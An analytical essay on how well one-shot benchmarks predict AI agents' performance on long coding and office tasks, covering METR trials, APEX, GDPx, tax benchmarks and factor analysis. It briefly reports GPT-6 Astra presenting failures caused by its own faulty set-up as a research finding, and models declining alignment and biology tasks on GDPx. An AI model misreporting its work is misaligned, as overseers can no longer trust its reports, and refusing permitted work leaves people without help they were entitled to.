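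FrontierCode builds the maintainers' standard into the benchmark. Lu, Pan and colleagues developed it with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). A patch scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as a "blocker". In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 49.1%, but on version 2.0, so its score isn't directly comparable with either figure.

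Blockers can be very strict. In one task, the agent had to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a longer warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The program behaves identically for now, but if someone later changed where the new function sends its text, the first line would go somewhere different from the rest. A maintainer has good reason to object. FrontierCode fails the whole task for this, whereas at work the maintainer would probably leave a one-line comment and the agent would fix the problem in a minute.

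### Separating the four causes

A few of these experiments change one thing and hold most others still:

| Possible cause | What changed | What stayed the same | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More files | Claude 2 got searched files instead of the right ones (Jimenez and colleagues) | Issues, model, tests | 4.8% → 1.96% |
| Longer work | Agents built on their own code instead of the developers' (Pan and colleagues) | Tasks, agents, tests | 5.6 points lower |
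| Stricter grading | Maintainers judged the patches as well as automated tests (METR) | The patches | 24 points lower |
| Harder problems | Claude Opus 4.6 worked without a human plan (Feng and colleagues) | Projects, files, tests | 58.3% → 16.7% |

The sizes of these gaps can't be added or ranked, because the models and tasks differ. The evidence is strongest for grading, because METR compared two verdicts on the same patches. Neither the problem's difficulty nor luck in the agent's run can explain the difference.

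Of the experiments here, the plan experiment comes closest to varying difficulty alone. People gave the agent the key steps in advance but no code. It then passed more than three times as often, while working for about as long as before (15 minutes instead of 18). But planning is only one part of what makes a problem hard, and someone who writes a good plan has already done some of the work.

Of the four factors, length has the weakest evidence. Pan and colleagues isolated the effect of inherited errors, which is one way that long work goes wrong, but they did so over a series of short tasks. No experiment above compares doing a single long project in one go with doing it in stages that each start from a correct version of the previous stage. LongCLI-Bench's projects are longer than those in Terminal-Bench, but they are also harder and have far more files, so the low scores often cited as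 evidence about length may partly reflect those differences.

Agents can also score low on tasks that need only small patches. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode is harder for agents than DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, even though its patches are smaller. The difficulty may come partly from the grading and partly from having to work out what the maintainer wants, since FrontierCode's instructions are only a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's.

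### Experienced developers with and without AI

Employers may care less about what an agent can finish alone than about whether it saves their staff time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised trial at METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they had known for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude models.

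Becker and colleagues found that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Ten of the original participants returned, and their tasks now took 18% less time with AI, compared with 4% less for the 47 new developers. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR (2026) calls the data an unreliable signal and thinks the real saving is probably larger.

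The study ran into problems because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged participation. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken. METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials, or fixed tasks that participants can't choose.

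The 2025 slowdown surprised many people because leading models could then resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues by themselves. But the two results don't contradict each other. A benchmark measures how often an agent finishes a task alone, while the trial measured how long a person takes with the agent's help, including the time to explain the job and check the result. Suppose a developer needs T minutes for a task without AI and c minutes to instruct an agent and review its patch. If the patch is usable with probability p and worthless otherwise, the expected time with AI is

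c + (1 − p)T

The agent saves time only if its chance of success, p, is greater than c/T, where c is the time spent on instruction and review and T is the time the task takes without AI. For a one-hour task with 30 minutes of instruction and review, an agent that succeeds half the time saves nothing. If maintainers would reject half of those successes, p falls to 25% and the task takes 75 minutes on average, a quarter longer than without AI.

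Real developers can do better than the formula predicts, since they may repair a faulty patch or do something else while they wait. The formula shows why it is hard to save time for an expert in a familiar codebase, because T is small and checking takes a large share of it. On an eight-hour task with an hour of instruction and review, even the agent with a 25% success rate would save an hour on average. The second trial was most likely to miss long tasks like this. One participant admitted to avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, for fear of having to do them without AI.

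## The measured gap in analytical and office work

A lawyer's advice or an analyst's report doesn't come with a test suite, so benchmarks for office work mostly rely on rubrics and expert judgment. Researchers have also run fewer experiments on office work that change one thing at a time. The closest to a matched pair are a one-shot benchmark and a workspace benchmark from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data for AI developers. The two benchmarks have three professions in common.

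### Bankers, consultants and lawyers

*The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of APEX, the one-shot benchmark, with 400 cases split evenly among investment banking, management consulting, corporate law and primary care medicine. Each prompt contains a request and the text of the source documents, 3.7 on average. The model returns one reply, and a judging model checks it against about 15 criteria. The score is the average share of criteria met.

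In one published example, a private equity firm wants to know what it would earn by buying a European wholesaler of heating and cooling supplies and selling it in 2028 or 2029. The prompt comes with one workbook and specifies the sale price to assume, how to divide the profit and how to round the results. To meet one criterion, the answer must put the investors' annual return from a 2028 sale within 0.3 percentage points of 29.79%.

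To build the workspace benchmark in *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) started with the files rather than the questions. Teams of professionals spent five to ten days on a client project, with one member playing the customer, and produced the usual emails, spreadsheets and slides. The 33 resulting "worlds" average 166 files each, and agents can use nine applications, including mail, chat and spreadsheets.

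The experts then wrote 480 tasks that depend on these files. One task is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from financial statements with a particular date. If both numbers were in the prompt, the task would be a single division.

Four models took early versions of both tests. The APEX figures here leave out medicine, which APEX-Agents doesn't cover:

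| | APEX: criteria met | APEX-Agents: criteria met | APEX-Agents: tasks with every criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.4% | 32.9% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.2% | 34.1% | 18.4% |
| Grok 4 | 63.2% | 30.3% | 15.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.5% | 34.8% | 18.4% |

Mercor's leaderboards used the first and last columns, which are 47 points apart on average. About a third of that gap comes from stricter scoring, because the last column gives no credit for incomplete work. When both tests are scored by the share of criteria met, the average gap is about 32 points (64.6% versus 33.0%).

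Those 32 points don't measure the effect of the workspace alone, because the tasks differ too. The experts who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks could test drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them based on the results, which favours tasks that these models fail. Grok 4 wasn't among the models they used, yet its score fell by a similar amount. APEX-Agents also has only about four criteria per task, all essential, so an agent can't earn points for easy ones.

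Task length doesn't explain the drop, since experts estimated that a task takes a person 1.8 hours in APEX-Agents and 2.7 hours in APEX. Choosing the right files probably explains only part of it. In PharmaCo, where the tasks stayed the same and only the choice of files changed, scores differed by 8.7 points, although the models were newer.

APEX-Agents also tests finished documents less than its setting suggests, because 422 of its 480 tasks only require the agent to send a message. On the 58 tasks that require a file, the three leading models scored 5 to 7 points lower. The agents did little obvious damage, deleting files in 36 of 30,720 runs, but their results were inconsistent. GPT-5.2 completed 40.0% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts but only 11.0% in all eight.

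### From 24% to 75% in eight months

Gemini 3 Flash had the top score on APEX-Agents, Mercor's workspace test, in January 2026, with 24.0%. By September, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 75.5%. The best score on APEX, the one-shot test, had risen much less, from 67.0% in November 2025 to 75.6%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 73.8% on APEX and 68.6% on APEX-Agents, a gap of only 5.2 points.

Some of the increase may come from changes to the test. The September leaderboard links to version 1.1 of the dataset and to a different agent program from the one used in January. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of the tools that office agents use, reports that the public leaderboard runs models at maximum reasoning effort with the latest application servers. A July revision of those servers added connections to two sources of financial data. The study's own APEX-Agents scores are not comparable with Mercor's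 because it used older servers and default reasoning effort.

Contamination could also have raised the scores. Vidgen and colleagues published every prompt, rubric and model answer in January, which lets others check the benchmark but also lets developers train on it. On BrowseComp, a web-browsing test, GPT-6 Sol's score fell from 89.4% on the original to 63.2% on Mercor's extended version, which has new questions. The new questions may be harder, so the drop doesn't prove that the model had seen the old ones.

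Still, neither explanation is likely to account for a threefold increase. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.8% on APEX-Accounting, a newer set of long tasks for which Mercor's page links to no public data. The low agent scores in January were mainly due to the limits of models at the time, so they are poor evidence that agents today can't handle a shared folder with 166 files.

### Databases and document archives

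The same pattern appeared earlier in data analysis. Spider 1.0, from 2018, tests whether a model can turn a plain-English question into a database query. By 2024 the best systems answered more than 90% of its questions correctly. Spider 2.0, released that year, uses company databases that can have over a thousand columns, and an agent may have to read documentation and write several queries in a row. An agent built on o1-preview, then a leading model, solved about a fifth of the tasks. As with Mercor's pair, both the problems and the working environment were harder, so the gap between the scores can't be attributed to either one alone.

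That gap has now closed too. On KramaBench, where agents search large collections of data files, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score above 80. AA-AnalystAgent, a newer test on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, has agents analyse data in spreadsheets.

Documents written for people can be harder to combine than database tables, because their units, dates and terms often don't match. Suppose an agent has to calculate what share of a region's harvest was exported. One yearbook gives the harvest in metric tons for the calendar year, and a trade report gives exports in short tons for a year that starts in July. A short ton is about 0.907 metric tons, so an agent that overlooks the units will overstate the share by about 10%. The mismatched years will add a further error, and the answer will still look plausible.

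OfficeQA Pro tests analytical and office work with 133 questions about US Treasury bulletins. In the StagedWorkspace experiment, GPT-5.4 got about a third of them wrong even in its best set-up. The documents all come from one source, so an agent that learns the bulletins' layout has an advantage it wouldn't have elsewhere.

*AGORA* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) collects 9,664 documents from eight fields, including law, agriculture and health care. The documents contain 372 million tokens, and even the collection for a single field is far too large for any model to read at once. An agent gets a question and the collection for that field, explores the files by typing commands, and submits a single number. Each of the 362 questions requires evidence from several files and avoids terms that would lead straight to the right documents.

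Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 54.7%. The order varied by field. Gemini scored 72% on the business questions and GPT-5.5 scored 38%, but GPT-5.5 led in finance by 54% to 41%. The exact size of these gaps is uncertain because there were only 50 business questions and 39 finance questions, but a single average clearly leaves out large differences between fields.

The selection of questions may also have helped Gemini. Guo and colleagues dropped every question that GPT-5.5 and two DeepSeek models had all answered correctly. This probably lowered those three models' scores more than Gemini's, and Gemini leads overall by less than 5 points.

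AGORA gives agents plain-text copies of the files in one flat folder, so they don't have to read scanned pages or work out which folder to open, as they would in a real archive. Requiring a numerical answer makes grading easy and consistent, but graders can't tell from a wrong number whether the agent missed a file, misread a date or forgot to convert a unit.

### Epoch AI's own work

For its Epoch Automation Reports, Epoch AI uses tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, whereas most benchmark makers write tasks specifically to test models. The idea goes back to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, in which researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks taken mostly from his own job. The agents failed all three, though Ho expected agents to manage them by the end of the decade.

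The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch grades their work by hand against the standard it expects of employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. Hong and colleagues report that in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65% on the rubric. This doesn't mean that the models can do 65% of the work, because they may have earned most of their points on the easier criteria, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their submissions if they had come from an employee.

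A partly correct deliverable can be worse than it looks. When GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs ended before the model could give an answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader would have drawn a false conclusion even if the rest of the experiment was sound.

In November, Hong tested six models, including the newly released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of other benchmarks. None of the six met Epoch's standard on any task from Epoch's own work, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt. They also rated their own output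 above better work by people.

If the tasks and grading stayed the same, Fable 5.2 scored about 17 points higher than a model that had shared first place only weeks earlier. Treating any of these scores as a lasting limit would be unwise.

Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Staff now partly automate that step. Removing solved tasks keeps a benchmark useful for comparing new models, but the average score then understates how much of the job AI can do. If ten tasks remain at 65% and models can do an eleventh perfectly, the average for all eleven is 68%. This difference grows as Epoch hands more tasks to AI and removes them from the benchmark.

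### Freelance projects, professions and tax returns

Four broader benchmarks have much lower scores than APEX-Agents. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, including 3D models, architecture, video, audio and web apps. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The newer models also ran in better harnesses, so better models account for only part of the increase.

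GPT-5.5's 6.3% contrasts sharply with its GDPval result, where it matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons. Both benchmarks compare AI with paid human work, but a PDF stage plan is much closer to what a language model normally produces than an animation or a 3D model is.

Agents' Last Exam comes from Dawn Song's team at the University of California, Berkeley, and covers 55 professions that don't involve physical work. According to Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE's Hardest Tier*, Fable 5 completed none of the hardest tasks when it came out in June 2026. But that score is weak evidence of how it performed on the rest of the test, and the *Veritas* audit found faulty graders in about a third of the tasks it checked.

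GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. When the benchmark launched in early November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, at 12%. By 26 November, Kan and colleagues had reported scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. Some of these models decline tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment for safety reasons, which lowers their total scores. These refusals matter to anyone who wants to use the models in those fields, but they make the totals a poor measure of ability.

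The most recent test of a single profession is the tax edition of Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), which appeared in October. Its 50 assignments have a median of 30 files each and a maximum of 123. The files include draft tax returns, contracts, payroll records and a photograph of a handwritten receipt. The agent has to produce a tax return, a technical review or advice for the client, and passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. The best pass rate was only 10.8%, by Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 9.2%. If each model attempted every assignment five times, as in one case that Surge AI describes, Sonnet 5.5 passed 27 of 250 attempts and Opus 5.5 passed 23, a difference too small to rank the three models.

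### Why the same model scores 9% and 74%

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% on APEX-Agents, 12% on GDPx and 9.2% on the tax benchmark. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the tests:

| | Best score | What counts | Choice of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 75.5%, September 2026 | Tasks that meet every criterion, about four each | Experts tried drafts on models from 2025 |
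| Epoch Automation Reports | About 82%, November 2026 | Share of the rubric met | Epoch's regular work, without the chart task |
| GDPx | 19.3%, November 2026 | Depends on the field, with no partial credit in law and finance | Experts looked for tasks that current models rarely solve |
| Remote Labor Index | 15.8%, July 2026 | Projects at least as good as a professional's | Real freelance projects |
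| DAYJOB: Tax | 10.8%, October 2026 | Tasks that meet at least 95% of the criteria | Assignments based on tax experts' work |

The choice of tasks is the most important reason for the low score on GDPx. Kan and colleagues explain that it takes real expertise to write a task that the best models solve less than 20% of the time. A benchmark made of such tasks will start with a low score almost by definition. This leaves room to measure progress, but it also means that the 12% score doesn't estimate how often an agent succeeds at ordinary legal or financial work. APEX-Agents was also difficult for the models its experts tried it on, but by September 2026 the models tested on it were almost a year newer, whereas GDPx started with tasks that were hard for the latest models.

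Pass rates also depend on how strict a test is, even among tests that require nearly complete work. Suppose an agent meets each criterion 93% of the time, independently of the others. On a task with four criteria, it meets all four 75% of the time. On a task with 30 criteria, a 95% threshold allows one miss, and the agent passes only 37% of the time. The tax benchmark may have more or fewer criteria, but the example shows that an agent's pass rate can differ greatly between tests even if it is equally good at the individual parts of the work.

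GDPx gives no partial credit in law and finance, and almost every model scores exactly zero on those tasks. To get more information from them, Kan and colleagues use partial credit in an alternative ranking.

An APEX-Agents request states what output the agent must produce, and the project folder contains every file it needs. DAYJOB also provides the files, but the agent must notice problems that the client didn't mention. In one assignment, an industrial services company believes it operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log records crews at work in five states. An agent that does exactly what the client asks could prepare a correct Alabama return and still miss most of the tax problem.

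This difference seems to matter more than the profession. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.8% on APEX-Accounting, and accountants and tax advisers do related work. Weaker knowledge of tax law alone is unlikely to explain a gap of over 50 points.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents and concluded that their tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect progress on these benchmarks to track real usefulness, but they wouldn't take a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job. This applies even to the Remote Labor Index, where scores are far lower than on the other two. A low score can come from demanding tasks rather than a realistic working environment.

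### Benchmarks made by sellers of training data

Some of these tests come from companies with an interest in the results. Mercor and Surge AI sell expert-made training data to AI developers. SemiAnalysis built GDPx with 14 specialised data partners, and credits start-ups that make training environments with much of the recent improvement in field-specific benchmarks. These companies benefit from publishing tests that current models fail, because a low score on a tax benchmark, for example, helps sell tax data.

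The same companies have good access to professionals, which academic researchers often lack. Mercor used 256 experts with an average of almost 13 years' experience to build APEX-Agents. Experts who hadn't worked on the tasks then attempted a fifth of them and found minor problems in 10%. The judging model's grades matched those of human graders on 98.5% of criteria. These checks are better than those of many academic benchmarks, and others can repeat them using the published data.

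The results also don't follow the commercial interest very closely. A Mercor benchmark has one of the highest scores in this group, and the Remote Labor Index, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety reports on, has one of the lowest. The interest is more likely to affect which tasks a company chooses and which failures it describes than to make the scores false. Companies that develop models have the opposite incentive, and OpenAI's GDPval, the best-known test of this kind, has some of the highest scores.

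### How the work fails

The reported failures fall into four overlapping kinds: missed evidence, wrong analysis, poor judgment and output in an unusable form. One mistake can lead to another.

| Failure | Example | Could a one-shot question test for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed evidence | An agent never opens the log of work in other states | No, if the prompt includes the log |
| Wrong analysis | An agent adds tonnes to short tons | Yes |
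| Poor judgment | An agent presents its own faulty set-up as a finding | Sometimes, if the prompt doesn't give the problem away |
| Unusable form | A chart contains too much to read | Only if the model has to produce the chart |

Hua and Lian directly measured how often agents miss evidence in PharmaCo, which scores alone don't show. APEX-Agents offers only indirect evidence of this. Listing files made up 16.7% of tool calls in successful runs and 12.3% in the other runs. This could mean that exploring the files helps agents succeed, or that easier tasks need fewer tool calls of other kinds. Vidgen and colleagues warn that the figures don't account for task difficulty.

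When the same agent succeeded in some runs of a task and failed in others, the successful runs were about six steps shorter on average, so more activity is not a sign that an agent is searching well. Failed runs may be longer because the agent keeps repeating a step that doesn't work. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most extreme case, using up its limit of 250 steps in 29.8% of its runs.

Wrong analysis includes mistakes in calculation and method, such as GPT-6 Astra's low output limit in the Epoch experiment. One-shot tests detect these mistakes better than other kinds. The wholesaler example from APEX requires a long, error-prone calculation, and the prompt supplies everything else. The models of 2025 met fewer than two thirds of the criteria in such investment banking cases, so a large part of the difficulty for them was present even without a workspace.

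Agents often get the form of a deliverable wrong in freelance work, where the deliverable is what the client pays for. According to a reader's comment below the article by Hong and colleagues, the work was below a professional standard in 45.6% of early agents' failures on the Remote Labor Index, and the deliverable was incomplete or malformed in 35.7%. These figures are second-hand and describe agents from 2025. In a milder case in 2026, Epoch asked Claude Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and gave the model many examples of Epoch's house style. The model produced a chart with too much information to be useful, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

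Poor judgment is the main theme of the tax benchmark. In one assignment, Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. US homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if they lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale. Both dates qualify, but the exclusion would lapse around the end of August 2027, so a sale delayed past then could become very expensive. The model that Surge AI calls Astra didn't mention this deadline in any of five attempts, while Opus mentioned it in all five.

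Opus made a different mistake when a separating couple asked how to divide their retirement accounts. Without checking, it told them they weren't legally married and advised them to keep the accounts separate. On the evidence of these two cases, neither model has better judgment in general.

Anna's question would fit into a short prompt without any files, because the deadline follows from her moving date and a well-known rule. A one-shot benchmark could therefore test some professional judgment if its rubric gave credit for unrequested warnings. The couple's case is harder to turn into a one-shot test, because stating in the prompt whether they were married would remove the assumption that Opus should have checked.

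## Whether one-shot scores predict performance on long tasks

One-shot benchmarks leave out the folder of files, the edits, the hours of work and the finished report, but they could still rank agents correctly if the models that score highest on them also do best in workspaces. In that case, all four premises of the case against one-shot benchmarks would still be true, but most people who compare models could ignore those premises. Employers use short reasoning tests for a similar reason. The tests are cheap, and employers expect applicants who do well on them to do well at the job, even though the job doesn't consist of puzzles.

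### Scores that rise and fall together

Researchers study this possibility with factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed to study human intelligence. It starts with a table of models' scores on several benchmarks and looks for a few hidden abilities that would explain why the scores go together. If there is only one such ability, then the score of model m on benchmark b, measured relative to the other models, is

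z(m, b) = λ(b) × g(m) + e(m, b)

Here g is the model's general ability, λ is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and e covers luck and any skill that only this benchmark requires.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this method to Artificial Analysis' leaderboard from 6 July 2026. Ninety-six entries had scores on all twelve benchmarks, though some were the same model with a different reasoning setting. Eight benchmarks cover skills such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions. The other four, including GDPval and Terminal-Bench, represent paid or agentic work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.79. The work benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other, and they didn't form a separate factor.

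Other studies also found that a single factor explains most of the variation in models' scores. It explained 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and 90% for 19 models on five one-shot tests in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports mean correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 from older studies.

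The number of factors depends partly on the statistical rule used. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) analysed 60 models on 44 benchmarks and, by Zhu's account, found eight factors. Individual pairs of benchmarks can also depart from the general pattern. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the correlation between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was only 0.04.

That last figure may be a fluke, because the study accepted pairs with as few as five models in common. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how unstable correlations from small samples can be. The correlation between MMLU and one measure of how well models recognise safe behaviour by agents was 0.85 for the first nine models and 0.16 for twenty.

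### What newer models have in common

Across a primary school, children with bigger feet read better because they are older and have had more lessons, but within one class, foot size is a poor guide to reading ability.

Models may resemble the children in this respect. Newer ones usually have had more computing power and better training, which helps on almost every test. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicts, the factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Models of the same age therefore still differ in general ability, but some of the apparent predictive power of one-shot tests comes from telling old models from new ones, which can be done from the release date alone.

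Zhu also predicted each work benchmark from the other eleven benchmarks. Using three factors instead of one reduced the mean squared error by only 0.037, on scores scaled to a variance of 1. Three factors did better with linear methods but worse with methods based on decision trees. Because the eleven predictors included the other work benchmarks, the experiment doesn't show how well exams alone would predict a work benchmark.

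### Forecasting agent scores from short questions

In 2024, Ruan and colleagues tried to predict how language models would perform on some tasks, including agent tasks, from their scores on others. They reduced the scores of each existing model to a few components and based their predictions on these. They called the resulting patterns observational scaling laws, because finding an ordinary scaling law involves training a series of models with more and more computing power and recording how performance grows. Their work was an early sign that agent performance might be predictable, but the agents of 2024 could manage only short tasks.

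Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, ran a more direct test. They took 14 models with known scores on four agent benchmarks and a pool of nearly 60,000 questions from 19 cheaper, non-agentic benchmarks, including HumanEval and MMLU. For each agent benchmark, they looked for 100 questions that together predict a model's score:

predicted score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

where each x is the model's result on one question and each w is a weight. They chose some questions only because the results on them ranked the models in nearly the same order as the agent benchmark. For the rest, they also considered how much a question contributed to the overall pattern of scores. To test the method, they left out one model at a time, chose the questions and weights using the other 13, and predicted the score of the missing one.

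| | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions that need web research) | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (repair with screenshots) | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose a bug) | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 points | 0.81 | 84% |

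These results are good for such a cheap test, and they are the best evidence for the objection. Song and colleagues estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $1.19 per task, so a full run of SWE-bench Verified costs about $595, whereas 100 of the short questions cost at most $12.

The experiment is weaker evidence about long professional work. None of the four benchmarks consists of projects that take a person days, and none requires an office deliverable. The 14 models all date from 2025 and early 2026, so the experiment tested predictions for a left-out model from the same generation, not a later one. The results also depend heavily on how the weights are fitted. To allow for luck in the agent scores, Song and colleagues repeatedly resampled the agent tasks during fitting. Without this step, the rank correlation for SWE-bench Verified fell from 0.67 to 0.39.

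Of the 100 questions that best predict performance on SWE-bench Verified, a text-only benchmark of software repair, 65 involve understanding images and only seven involve writing code. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models can already answer the simple coding questions, so those questions don't help to separate them. The 100 questions have predictive validity but hardly any content validity. Choosing questions this way is a legitimate way to build a proxy, but a developer can't tell from a low score what the agent did wrong.

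Other comparisons are less favourable to one-shot scores. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) tested agents on ordinary business jobs with text files, spreadsheets of raw data and databases. None of the original Qwen3 models did better than the older Qwen2.5 72B, although Epoch AI's general capability index puts the largest Qwen3 model more than ten points ahead of it. *APTBench* (2025) found that MMLU, GSM8K and a coding test predicted agent scores poorly. But it compared the test scores of base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions, with the agent scores of their finished versions, so the models had a lot of training between the two measurements.

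A low correlation can also be the agent benchmark's fault. Noise in either test weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests. Hardy and colleagues estimated that the reliability of agent benchmarks for ranking underlying models ranges from 0.148 to 0.841. Even a perfect one-shot test would then have a correlation of at most 0.38 with the noisiest of these benchmarks and 0.92 with the most reliable.

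### Rank, score and acceptance

A manager might want to know which of two agents is better, how many tasks an agent will complete, or whether its reports can go to a client. A test can be good for answering one of these questions and useless for another.

In Song and colleagues' results, the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified have the smallest error but rank the models least accurately, probably because the models' scores are so close that a two-point error is enough to swap two of them. Such a forecast gives a good estimate of how many bugs an agent will fix, but it is a poor basis for choosing an agent.

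An exam can also rank agents correctly while overstating how well they will do in a workspace. If every agent scored exactly 30 points lower in the workspace, the ranking would stay the same, but anyone who took the exam scores literally would expect far too much. In early versions of Mercor's two benchmarks, the gap was about that large, and the ranking changed as well. Of the four models tested on both, Claude Opus 4.5 met the fewest criteria on the one-shot test and the most on the workspace test. This is weak evidence because there were only four models and their scores were similar, but a buyer would have to rely on this sort of comparison.

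Whether an agent's work is acceptable depends on a standard, so a correlation between scores can't show that any agent is good enough. The correlation would stay the same if every agent's score fell by half. Someone has to decide what counts as usable and then examine the work, as Hong and colleagues did at Epoch AI.

A model with a higher overall rating can also produce deliverables that are worse in some respects. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 90 Elo points above GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase, its test of long knowledge work. That gap corresponds to Astra winning 63% of comparisons. Astra's analysis was better, but its presentation was worse. A bank that sends reports straight to clients might prefer Sol despite its lower overall rating.

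### A high correlation and the wrong leader

The following table has invented scores for eight models, from the oldest to the newest:

| | One-shot score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 5 |
| Model B | 42 | 10 |
| Model C | 55 | 22 |
| Model D | 66 | 31 |
| Model E | 78 | 45 |
| Model F | 90 | 68 |
| Model G | 91 | 64 |
| Model H | 92 | 60 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.98, and the rank correlation is 0.90. The one-shot test puts 25 of the 28 possible pairs (89%) in the right order. A straight line through the data predicts the agent scores with an average error of 3.9 points, about the same as in Song and colleagues' experiment.

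But anyone choosing an agent today would consider only F, G and H, and the one-shot test ranks these three in the reverse of their order on long tasks, a correlation of −1. The overall correlation is high because it includes the five older models, and even an imprecise test can show that model H is better than model A.

The one-shot test may well rank the real leading models correctly. The example shows only that a correlation of 0.98 across all models isn't enough to tell whether it does. Researchers also need the correlation among models of similar ability, which they can estimate only roughly because few models lead at any one time.

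### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks in a single number for each model. A simple average wouldn't work, because few models have taken every benchmark and 40% on a hard test can be a better result than 80% on an easy one. Ho and colleagues dealt with this problem in 2025, when they put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

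score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A program finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. Epoch AI then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, and one with 160 scores 73%. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 120, the same two models score 95% and 98%. The method can therefore use hard tests to compare new models and easy tests to compare old ones, as long as enough models have scores on both.

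Epoch AI's data for models released up to early August 2026 closely resemble the invented table. The index runs from 54 for a small model from 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5. But Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are within 1.5 points of each other, and each has a 90% interval about six points wide. The index can easily be used to tell generations apart, but not to tell which of these four models is best.

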